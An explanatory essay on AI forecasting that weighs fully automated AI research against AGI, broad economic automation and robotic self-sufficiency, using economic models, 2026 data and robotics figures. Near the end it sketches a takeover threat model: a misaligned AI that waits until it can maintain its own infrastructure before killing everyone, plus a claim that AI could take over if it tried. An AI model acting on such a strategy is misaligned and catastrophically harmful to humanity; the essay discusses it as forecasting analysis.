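Fully automated AI research and AGI might still arrive together if research judgment were the last part of the job to be automated and required general intelligence. AI has improved at judging research faster than many forecasters expected. Anthropic gave its models records of real research sessions and compared their choice of next step with the human researcher's. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026, according to gentic.news, a technology site. Anthropic still rated people's judgment higher on which problems matter.

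P-Zero Research tests AI systems' research taste. In its preliminary results, reported by the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 does as well as "expert humans". Because of this result, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the project, raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. He also raised his estimate of how much more a researcher with the best taste achieves than one with average taste, from 3.7 times to 4 times. Daniel Kokotajlo did not change his estimates because he already expected AI's taste to improve faster than that.

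The tasks in P-Zero's test have checkable answers. Taste matters most when the answer won't be known for months, such as when a company chooses between two designs for its next large model. AI could match experts on checkable questions and still make these choices badly, though human experts also get little practice at them because a company makes so few.

Still, these results go against forecasters' usual assumption that AI will finish with coding before it acquires taste. In the same months that Opus 5 matched experts in P-Zero's test, OpenAI's agents failed three quarters of the tasks in one kind of coding. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected the Automated Coder sooner because of P-Zero's result, arguing that if human-level taste is close, human-level coding probably is too. The last tasks to be automated may be a miscellaneous collection rather than the ones that require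 the most intelligence.

Academic scientists already use AI to choose research topics and to carry out the work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were looking for a direction often asked it to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. More than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing. The messages don't show how often scientists took the advice.

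### Why the last tenth of the work matters

Whatever the last tasks are, they limit how much AI can speed up the rest. The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out the rule for computer programs, and it applies equally well to research. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours and AI takes over 90 of them. Even if the AI does its part instantly, people still need 10 hours for the rest, so the project can't go more than 10 times as fast. If the AI does its part 10 times as fast as people would, it needs 9 hours, and the whole project takes 19 hours, which is about 5.3 times as fast as before.

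| Share of the work AI takes over | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast | Speedup if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

With very fast AI, increasing the automated share of research from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times. This is why forecasters care so much about *full* automation, and why the last few tasks are worth arguing about.

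At Anthropic, Claude wrote so much code that people couldn't review it fast enough, which the company called a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Similarly, Erdil and Barnett argue that software libraries and laboratory equipment have automated large parts of scientific research without dramatically accelerating it, which suggests that the remaining parts limited the overall pace.

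OpenAI's figures may show the same effect. Grendel1209 (2026) noted in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that researchers' use of agents had risen about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. Researchers may have been unable to think of enough worthwhile experiments or to check enough results. A chip shortage would produce the same pattern, as would agents that improved each experiment instead of increasing the number of experiments.

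The law assumes that the remaining human work stays the same, but it might grow or shrink. It could grow because more output may take longer to check. If the project in the example needed 5 extra hours to review the AI's work, people would spend 15 hours on it and the limit would fall from 10 to under 7. On the other hand, a company could use cheap AI labor to reduce the human work. Instead of having a person spend a day choosing the best of ten small experiments, it could have the AI run all ten, if it had enough chips.

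The best outside measurement of the overall speedup comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

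That is a larger speedup than the work Claude led could produce by itself. Under Amdahl's law, even if that 26% of the work had taken no human time, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. So if METR is right, much of the benefit must come from the larger share of the work, which people still lead with AI's help. But the estimate is imprecise. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

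AI research is therefore well short of full automation. It is probably also short of parity, the point at which losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the most advanced agents for three months. That is a large share, but at parity they would give up the whole team.

Supervision might be the last task to be automated. According to Kahn, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September that he expected AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident companies were in their monitoring. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters similarly thinks that alignment could delay the Automated Coder, because a company can't hand its code to agents it doesn't trust. If so, people might keep supervising the research long after AI could do it without them, and full automation could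 come after AGI even though AI had been capable of it earlier.

### What the order means for forecasts

Some of the disagreement about whether AGI or automated AI research comes first is due to different definitions of AGI. If AGI means TED-AI, which matches top experts at nearly everything, then it can almost certainly do AI research, so automated research must come earlier or at the same time. If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, automated research could easily come later, because most well-educated adults can't do AI research.

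If AI research is fully automated before AI is general, forecasters need two estimates, one for when AI takes over the research and one for how long the remaining abilities take after that. They can't simply extend the rate of progress under human researchers to predict when general AI will arrive. The automation of research would also give them some warning before it does.

If fully automated AI research and AGI arrive together, the argument that automated research would bring AGI forward no longer works. The date would matter just as much, because AI could still improve extremely fast afterward. But forecasters might do better to watch whichever signs are easiest to measure, including how well AI does ordinary jobs. If research is the last work to be automated, the automation of ordinary jobs would be the earlier sign, and a company's continued need for researchers would not be evidence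 that AGI was far off.

The evidence from 2026 favors AI research being fully automated before TED-AI arrives, though perhaps not long before. AI already does a large share of the engineering, its research taste is improving quickly, and the companies are training it to do AI research. The same training methods would probably work for many other jobs soon afterwards.

Forecasts of research automation would still be useful even if the gap between full automation and AGI were very short, because partial automation can bring AGI much closer before either milestone arrives, as it does in Davidson's model. Suppose AGI is eight years away at the human pace of progress. After two years, AI takes over 90% of AI research and makes it 5 times as fast. The remaining six years of progress then take a little over one year, so AGI arrives after about three years instead of eight. AI might take over the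 last 10% of research only in the same month that it becomes general. A forecaster who therefore ignored research automation and extrapolated from the human pace would predict AGI almost five years too late.

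## Does automating the wider economy matter more?

Ordinary work makes up far more of the economy than research does. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software-only acceleration could last, also argue on economic grounds that automated research should not be the main focus. They think most of AI's value, and most of its effect on growth, will come from automating ordinary work across the whole economy.

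In their article for Epoch AI, they accept that a technology used only to automate research and development, in every field, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. That would more than double the growth rate of most rich countries. But they argue that the same technology would be worth even more doing other jobs.

### How much growth comes from research

US labor productivity, or output per hour of work, grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett estimate how much of this came from research:

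1. About half came from capital deepening, which means that each worker had more equipment, buildings and software to work with.
2. About 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that remains after economists account for extra labor and capital.
3. Privately funded research contributed about 0.2 of those 0.8 points, by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate.
4. Publicly funded research contributed about another 0.2. It is only a quarter of all research spending, but economists think its benefits spread further.
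5. Research therefore contributed 0.4 points out of 1.9, or about 20%.

The other 0.4 points of total factor productivity came from things like better management, practice, and firms learning one another's methods.

Their second figure is an elasticity of output, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%. For labor in the United States it is about 0.6. Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity for research at about a fifth of that, or 0.12. Official statistics may miss some of the benefits of research, but Erdil and Barnett calculate that its elasticity would be only about 0.3 even if research accounted for all growth in total factor productivity.

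The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. They reason that anyone who wants to create as much value as possible should automate whatever the economy pays the most for.

Broad automation could also make growth accelerate. Companies can build more machines but not more workers, so adding machines alone brings diminishing returns. If output has an elasticity of 0.6 with respect to labor and 0.4 with respect to capital, doubling the machines raises output by only about 32%. Once AI can do the workers' jobs, companies can expand labor by building more AI. Doubling both machines and AI labor doubles output, and the extra output can be invested in more of each. If the economy also becomes more efficient as it grows, doubling the inputs more than doubles output, and growth keeps speeding up. Erdil and Barnett call this a "general automation explosion"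 and think it could make growth at least ten times as fast as today. Research would also speed up, mainly because the rest of the economy could supply it with more equipment and infrastructure.

### Value and trigger

Automating the wider economy could create most of AI's value even if automating AI research is what starts an acceleration. Suppose a company fully automates its AI research in 2029, and this leads by 2031 to an AI that can do most office jobs. In 2035, nearly all the value of AI might come from accounting, sales and customer service. But a forecaster in 2028 who wanted to know when AI would take over office jobs would have needed to estimate when AI research would be automated.

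Forecasters can therefore learn little about the trigger from the 20% figure. Erdil and Barnett's arguments about the shortage of chips and the range of skills research requires are relevant to the trigger, but neither argument depends on how much research has contributed to growth.

AI could also become dangerous without adding much to economic output, as Kokotajlo argued when he objected to using growth to measure AI progress. The economist Jones (2026) makes a similar point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Production is like a chain, so strengthening a few links does little for output while others remain weak, but breaking one can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might barely raise growth, yet help somebody hack the financial system or a virology lab.

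The same goes for national power. A government that automated research on AI, chips, cyberattacks and weapons might gain a large advantage over its rivals while its consumer economy grew at the usual pace. The size of the research sector doesn't matter to someone worried about such an advantage.

### What research could do with more researchers

Research may have contributed little to past growth because there were so few researchers. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a scientist, and a scientist can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day. AI could remove both limits, so research's past contribution may be a poor guide to its potential.

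Erdil and Barnett's own figures can illustrate this. The country spends 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. AI labor worth 5% of the national wage bill would raise the total supply of labor by 5%, but if companies used it all for research, it would double the research workforce. The table shows how much output would rise in each case, with elasticities of 0.6 and 0.12.

| AI labor, compared with all human labor | Rise in output if AI does ordinary work | Rise in output if AI does research |
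|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 9% |
| 50% | 28% | 33% |
| 100% | 52% | 44% |
| 900% | 298% | 87% |

The first AI workers would be worth more as researchers, but a very large number would be worth more in ordinary jobs. The calculation is crude because it counts all research spending as labor, leaves out the years that research can take to produce benefits, and applies an elasticity estimated from a period of slow growth to enormous changes. If labor produced only half the benefit of research spending, the 9% would fall to about 4% and ordinary work would overtake research sooner. Still, the figures are consistent with a future in which research comes first and ordinary work later produces most of the value.

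Erdil and Barnett could reply that companies won't use AI in this way. Most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that pays for it, so an AI company should earn more by selling AI for ordinary work. This argument is good for research in general but weaker for AI research, because a company that discovers a better training method can keep it secret for a while and use it in its own next model.

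There are other reasons to expect AI companies to automate their own research early. The first AI that can do a whole job may be expensive to run, so it would make sense to use it where salaries are highest, and AI researchers are among the best-paid workers in the world. AI research also doesn't require a professional license. Mistakes in it usually do little harm, since a bad idea usually leads only to a failed experiment, whereas an AI surgeon would have to be right nearly every time.

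### Weak links

Broad automation might take a long time to raise growth much. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models US production as a large set of tasks that are all essential. Free, instant architectural drawings, for example, wouldn't make bricklayers faster, so bricklaying would limit how many houses a builder could finish.

Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by a factor of

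(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the US economy. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, which they take to be about a third of the economy, or half of all pay for labor. With s at one third and σ at their preferred value of 0.3, the factor is 1.5 to the power 0.43, or about 1.19.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
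|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At an elasticity of 0.3, AI could do every office task in the country instantly and for free, and the economy would be only about a fifth larger. This weakens the case that software alone will transform the economy, but it is also a problem for Erdil and Barnett. If tasks depend on one another this much, AI could take over many jobs before growth changed noticeably, and most of the acceleration would come when it took over the last few.

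History supports their emphasis on breadth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity since then. Machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, but most of the benefit came from giving them new ones.

The model also produces forecasts. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti calculated that automation would make output 4% higher by 2040 than it would be if growth stayed constant, and 19% higher by 2060. Their March version uses a lower elasticity and has two main cases:

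- If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes are 13% higher by 2060.
- If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In practice, an infinite income means that the model has stopped describing a real economy.

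The second case is meant as an extreme, since it starts with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the rate in the first. The gap between the two cases shows how much the results depend on whether AI resembles earlier machines.

Neither case can show which milestone matters more, because the model assumes that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. AI takes over research and ordinary work at the same pace, so AI research can't be automated first. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model also has only one general stock of ideas. An idea about training AI counts for as much as an idea about packaging, so the model can't represent AI that improves itself. It also leaves out digital workers that companies can copy, and it doesn't let researchers concentrate on the tasks that are holding production back. Coey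 admits that these additions are much easier to suggest than to build.

Another weakness is the data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how quickly each industry had automated its tasks. They calculate from those estimates that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each does. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1 points. They warn that their numbers may change.

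Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that the elasticity stops mattering once machines can do the tasks holding the economy back. The writer predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because they expect robots to match typical human workers at general labor by about 2030. There is little disagreement about the economics, since growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model when machines can do everything.

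### Has ordinary work gone first?

Erdil and Barnett expect "a series of highly disruptive waves of automation" before AI causes explosive economic growth or comparable progress in medicine and technology. These waves would displace workers on a large scale and change what the public thinks of AI, and the whole transition would take several years or decades. A rapid takeoff that began while most people still had their usual jobs would prove them wrong. None has happened, so the evidence from 2026 can only suggest which kind of automation is ahead.

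The United States has not had a large wave of job losses so far. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026 because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or roughly one American worker in 800. The count leaves out companies that stopped hiring or didn't replace people who left. In June, the bank estimated AI's net effect at about 11,000 lost jobs a month in the industries AI affects. But some companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts attributed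 to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, which doesn't look like the start of a sustained rise.

Young workers may be worse off than the totals suggest. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites research from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that put employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI about 19% below where it would otherwise have been. If companies are automating mainly by hiring fewer beginners, layoff counts will leave out most of the effect on jobs.

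AI has also created jobs, mostly by making companies build things. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centers is 319,000 above its normal trend. Lichtenberg concludes that AI so far looks "more like a capital expenditure boom than a productivity revolution". *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that evidence of productivity gains in ordinary workplaces is still scarce. It cites a finding by the analytics company ActivTrak that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. This is weak evidence against productivity gains from AI, because people with too much work may be the most likely to try it.

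AI companies' revenue gives a more favorable picture of broad automation. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times what it was a year earlier. Customers are clearly buying AI for work. But at those rates the two companies together would earn about $107 billion a year, about half of one percent of what the US economy pays for labor, even if every customer were American. AI might do a larger share of the work than that suggests, since it can cost much less than a person. Growth may be slowing, though. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion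 Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's sales in late November at the same annual rate as two months earlier.

AI has changed work much faster inside AI companies than in the wider economy. At Anthropic, AI already writes most of the code and leads about a quarter of the research. National statistics show no change on that scale. This is weak evidence that AI research will be automated before most ordinary work.

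One reason for caution is that AI companies were always likely to use their own tools first. Only 25% of US workplaces used AI at all in Goldman Sachs's latest figures, so AI may be able to do many jobs that employers haven't yet given it. Slow adoption still counts against Erdil and Barnett's prediction, however, because they predicted that workers would actually lose their jobs. If other employers remain slow to adopt AI, AI research could be fully automated while people still do ordinary work that AI could take over.

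A second reason is that companies tend to automate during recessions. The Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Briggs expects AI to eventually displace up to 9% of workers, and much of that could happen only in the next recession. A recession in 2027 could therefore produce the first of Erdil and Barnett's waves before anyone had fully automated AI research.

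Programming is part of AI research, but it is also an ordinary, well-paid job in thousands of companies that do no AI research. The speed at which AI has taken over coding at Anthropic may be better evidence of which tasks are easy to check than of whether research will be automated before everything else.

Better evidence about the order of automation comes from work that AI does badly. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) tested AI agents on three tasks from its writer's own job. One was copying a finished article into two publishing systems, a routine task that took him about two hours. Claude could not reliably copy and paste the text, and ChatGPT's agent copied the article but made up the footnotes. METR's time horizons for this kind of work, which requires looking at a screen and clicking, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Agents have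 improved a great deal since, and the horizons for screen work were growing about as fast as the others. But Erdil and Barnett expected AI to automate routine office work before research, and some of the most routine office work lagged behind software.

The same article gives a reason that good results on tests don't lead directly to lost jobs. By February, models had already matched human experts on OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, with little visible effect on the economy. When AI takes over one part of a job, people spend more time on the parts that remain. If AI wrote better questions for Epoch AI's podcast than its staff could, the staff would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

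Erdil and Barnett expected mass job losses to turn people's attention to AI before any great acceleration. Public opinion has changed roughly when they predicted, but for a different reason, since there has been no great wave of layoffs. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers went against development in the November elections. Voters were worried about electricity and water as well as jobs.

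### When broad automation is the better milestone

Broad automation is the better event to forecast for questions about workers. If a handful of companies automated all their AI research tomorrow, they might replace several thousand people, and the direct effect on national wages would be too small to measure.

Suppose a government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages. If AI takes over jobs that account for a fifth of all wages, and the people who held them find no other work, the government loses a tenth of its revenue. To plan for that, its finance ministry needs to know how many jobs AI will take, how quickly, and what the displaced workers will do next. It has much less need to know whether AI can choose good experiments.

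Wages also depend on which tasks are left for people. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines eventually do everything, all income goes to the owners of capital. If a small set of essential tasks always needs people, nearly all income eventually goes to workers, because machines make everything else so plentiful that only human labor is scarce. Both outcomes could begin with fully automated AI research, so a forecaster couldn't predict wages from its date alone.

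Job losses are probably a better guide to public opinion than automated research, which the public doesn't see. The votes on data centers suggest that forecasters should watch electricity bills too.

Broad automation is easier to check, too. Governments publish figures on jobs and wages every month, so forecasters don't have to rely on AI companies to judge their own success. But if AI research is automated first, unemployment could still be low when AI progress starts to accelerate, and someone waiting for job losses would get no warning.

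A ten-year wage forecast should therefore still include a date for automated AI research, because the slow job losses of 2023 to 2026 could be a poor guide to losses after that date.

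## Does ability in the physical world matter more?

A company that fully automated its AI research would still need people for almost everything the AI runs on. People mine the quartz for its chips, operate the factories that make them, and repair the power lines to its data centers. If all these people stopped working, the automated researchers would keep going only until something important broke. On this view, the decisive event comes later, when AI can maintain and expand the physical infrastructure it depends on.

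### AI that could survive without people

In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra turned this idea into a milestone, which she called a self-sufficient AI population. The population includes the AI's chips, power plants, factories and robots, and it must be able to keep growing if all humans died. At first the AI might make its code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, etch chips, build data centers, and find new materials when the old ones ran short.

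An AI that could run a power plant doesn't meet the milestone if people still run the power plants. Software could meet Cotra's 2020 definition of transformative AI before anyone had deployed it, but she now thinks it useful for the milestone to depend on deployment. She expects AI companies and chip factories to race to automate themselves as soon as AI is good enough, and anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about what will happen. Forecasters using this milestone have to predict what companies will do as well as what AI can do.

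In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee argue mostly about robots and factories. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never does. However, he wouldn't be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years.

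### From research to production

In a later article in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applies her three grades of automation (adequacy, parity and supremacy) to AI production as well as AI research. Production covers chips, chip factories, the companies that equip those factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. Of the six resulting milestones, she expects AI to pass the three for research first. She suggests a couple of years between adequacy and parity in research, then at most another year to supremacy, because at parity AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

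Cotra expects those researchers to produce AI that can learn a new skill from a tiny fraction of the data that today's systems need. That AI could then learn mining, electrical engineering, chip manufacturing and robot control. After that, reaching the production milestones would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machinery for it to operate.

Once AI reached supremacy in production, human involvement would worsen the result in any physical contest with a measurable outcome, such as mining ore or launching a spacecraft. Every country would depend on an automated military, and Cotra thinks AI could easily take over the world if it tried. A barely self-sufficient AI population would come well before supremacy in production.

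Much of this depends on how quickly AI can learn things that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because it would have lost what thousands of workers knew, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because they badly want more chips, and that a sufficiently capable AI could recover the rest by trial and error. Her first reply works for chip factories, which are few and very profitable, but less well for the thousands of small suppliers behind them, where she relies on general-purpose robots that can learn unfamiliar jobs.

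### Three feedback loops

Production matters to forecasters even if they don't care whether AI could outlive people, because more chips would speed up AI progress. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could help produce better AI.

| Loop | What AI contributes | What has to happen before AI benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Better algorithms and training methods | A company trains or updates a model |
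| Chip design | Chips that do more calculation | Factories make and install the new chips |
| Chip production | More chip factories, machinery and power | Somebody builds them |

Fully automated AI research starts the software loop at once, on chips the company already has. The chip design loop needs working factories, which people can still run. The production loop needs a lot of physical work, so it is the slowest to start. It is also the one that could relieve a shortage of chips for experiments.

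Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, nevertheless think the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is that industry can grow without new ideas. A second identical factory with its own supplies produces as much as the first, whereas a second identical researcher may only rediscover what the first found.

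The AI Futures Project's model leaves out the automation of hardware research and any unprecedented speed-up in chip production, so its forecasters adjust for these by hand. Eli Lifland shortens his forecast of takeoff from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, mainly to account for automated hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. Another forecaster, Brendan, sets a maximum length for takeoff in each run of the model, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no limit. An eight-year takeoff, for example, has a one in four chance of being cut to five years and a one in four chance of being cut to two.

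That correction seems right, because new factories can't do much for a takeoff that ends before they open, but they could restart one that had stalled for lack of chips.

### How fast could industry grow?

An industrial explosion is a rapid and sustained acceleration in the growth of physical production. It could happen once machines can do nearly all the work of making more machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates its speed from US government tables that show what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017:

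1. Binder replaces the human workers with robots and computer chips, which the same industries can make.
2. He assumes that the economy reinvests everything it produces.
3. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could expand together.

As a result, output doubles about once a year. As a simplified example, if machinery worth $100 billion could build another $70 billion worth each year, and the new machinery started building more immediately, the total would double in roughly a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it can't manufacture workers. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

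*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a wider range, based on how quickly people now build factories and robots and how quickly living things reproduce.

| Basis of the estimate | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Binder's basic calculation | About 1 year |
| The same, with time for construction | Well under 2 years |
| The same, with half of output going to people | 20 months |
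| The same, without fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Current rates of building factories and robots | A few years to a few months |
| Comparison with living things | Weeks or days |

The estimates based on living things show only that such growth is physically possible. Bacteria can double very quickly, but nobody knows how to build one that makes chips.

Binder's figures have a firmer basis, but they describe an economy that has already automated its production. He expects the transition to that economy to be slower. Investors would compete for scarce machine tools and construction workers, so prices of physical goods would rise at first, and factories might hire more people. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. He also assumes that AI can already do any remote job, and automated AI research would still have to produce such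 AI.

Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases of an industrial explosion. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots and factories reproduce themselves. In the third, machines build things atom by atom. Growth could therefore speed up while people still did most of the physical work.

An industrial explosion might come long before a self-sufficient AI population, because the last few human tasks matter much less for growth than for self-sufficiency. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of many physical jobs and keep people for the rest. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, somebody has to be at that mine, and the same is true of crawl spaces and telephone poles all over the world. Such an economy would collapse without people. But Binder points out that if people had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move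 to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. Retraining and moving everyone would be harder than this suggests.

### Robots in 2026

Robots have improved quickly, though mostly in tests that leave out the hardest parts of physical work. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 models can operate a humanoid's whole body, including its fingers, and can adapt to an unfamiliar robot in only a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's own success rates for a humanoid using the models to pick things up, which were about 76% from a shelf, 68% from a table and 46% from the floor. Even at the shelf, a robot that made one attempt a minute would fail about 14 times an hour. The figures also don't cover how long the robot would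 run before it needed repair.

Success varied widely even between similar tasks. With a different type of hand, the same kind of humanoid succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of attempts at screwing one in. It tied a trash bag in 44% of attempts. A pair of robot arms with simple grippers succeeded at general picking and placing about 74% of the time.

General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. After letting them practice, Artificial Analysis (2026) had them attempt ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid. The simulation leaves out a good deal, such as motor wear and the damage a mistake can do. Anthropic has found that results depend heavily on how a model is connected to the robot. Models mostly fail when they drive each joint directly. They can complete some real tasks when they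 supervise a separate controller trained for the purpose, but they can't yet control a humanoid without one.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. Binder agrees, and notes that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. If they are right, better AI could make existing machinery much more useful, and automated AI research would help a great deal.

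Lee thinks robot bodies are a serious problem too, because human hands are full of touch sensors and human bodies repair themselves. Durability greatly affects the economics. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour. If its elbow failed beyond repair after a week, it would have saved only about $5,000. A smarter controller might reduce wear, but someone would still have to design and test a more durable elbow.

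### Would physical ability follow quickly?

Even if automated researchers solved robot control overnight, companies would still have to build the robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in Western countries, though converting a car factory can take as little as six months. The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor lift a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the entire current supply of reducers, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year.

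Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. If production then doubled every year from the middle of that higher range, there would be 100 million humanoids by about 2034, ignoring any that wore out. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion.

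The estimates may be too slow for a world with automated researchers, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers run the expansion and mostly leave out robots that build robots. There is also a precedent for rapid growth in the Second World War, when US fighter production went from growing by about 25% a year to nearly tripling each year. But even with government funding and wartime urgency, synthetic rubber production took four years to build up from almost nothing.

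Testing could take longer than construction. In his discussion with Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI for real-world use has to encounter real failures before it can learn from them. That takes time, and people may not want the AI tested on them. Lee saw delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company behind them was much larger, but its robots were still uncommon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that abundant AI labor could partly make up for slow real-world testing with simulations and much better-designed experiments. Simulation should help more with teaching a robot to grip than with finding out whether its gears last five years.

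Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. The industry isn't heavily regulated, and AI companies could buy or build parts of the supply chain that were slow to automate. Binder adds that if one state or country banned the robots, another would welcome them. This is persuasive for chip factories, where robots would rarely meet the public, but less so for mines, power lines and data centers, which people live near. Voters rejected data centers in November 2026, but they couldn't have voted on a better training algorithm, and most would probably never have heard of it.

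The delays therefore look likely to last years rather than months, and to last the decades Lee expects only if robot bodies need an entirely new technology. Cotra thinks a new technology might provide a shortcut. Very capable AI could direct laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves, and so become self-sufficient without hundreds of millions of robots. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find such a technology, but thinks it might take decades.

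A forecaster who expects automated AI research to lead to general learning ability should expect large-scale physical automation some years later. If automated research improved only software and mathematics, knowing when it would arrive would help little in forecasting robotics, and the forecaster would do better to watch how many robots companies build and how often the robots break.

### Which milestone to watch for which outcome

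Self-sufficiency is the clearest marker for one danger, that AI pursuing its own goals kills everyone. An AI that planned to survive would have to wait until it could maintain its own power supply, because killing everyone sooner would destroy it too. An AI that didn't care about surviving, or that misjudged its chances, might act earlier.

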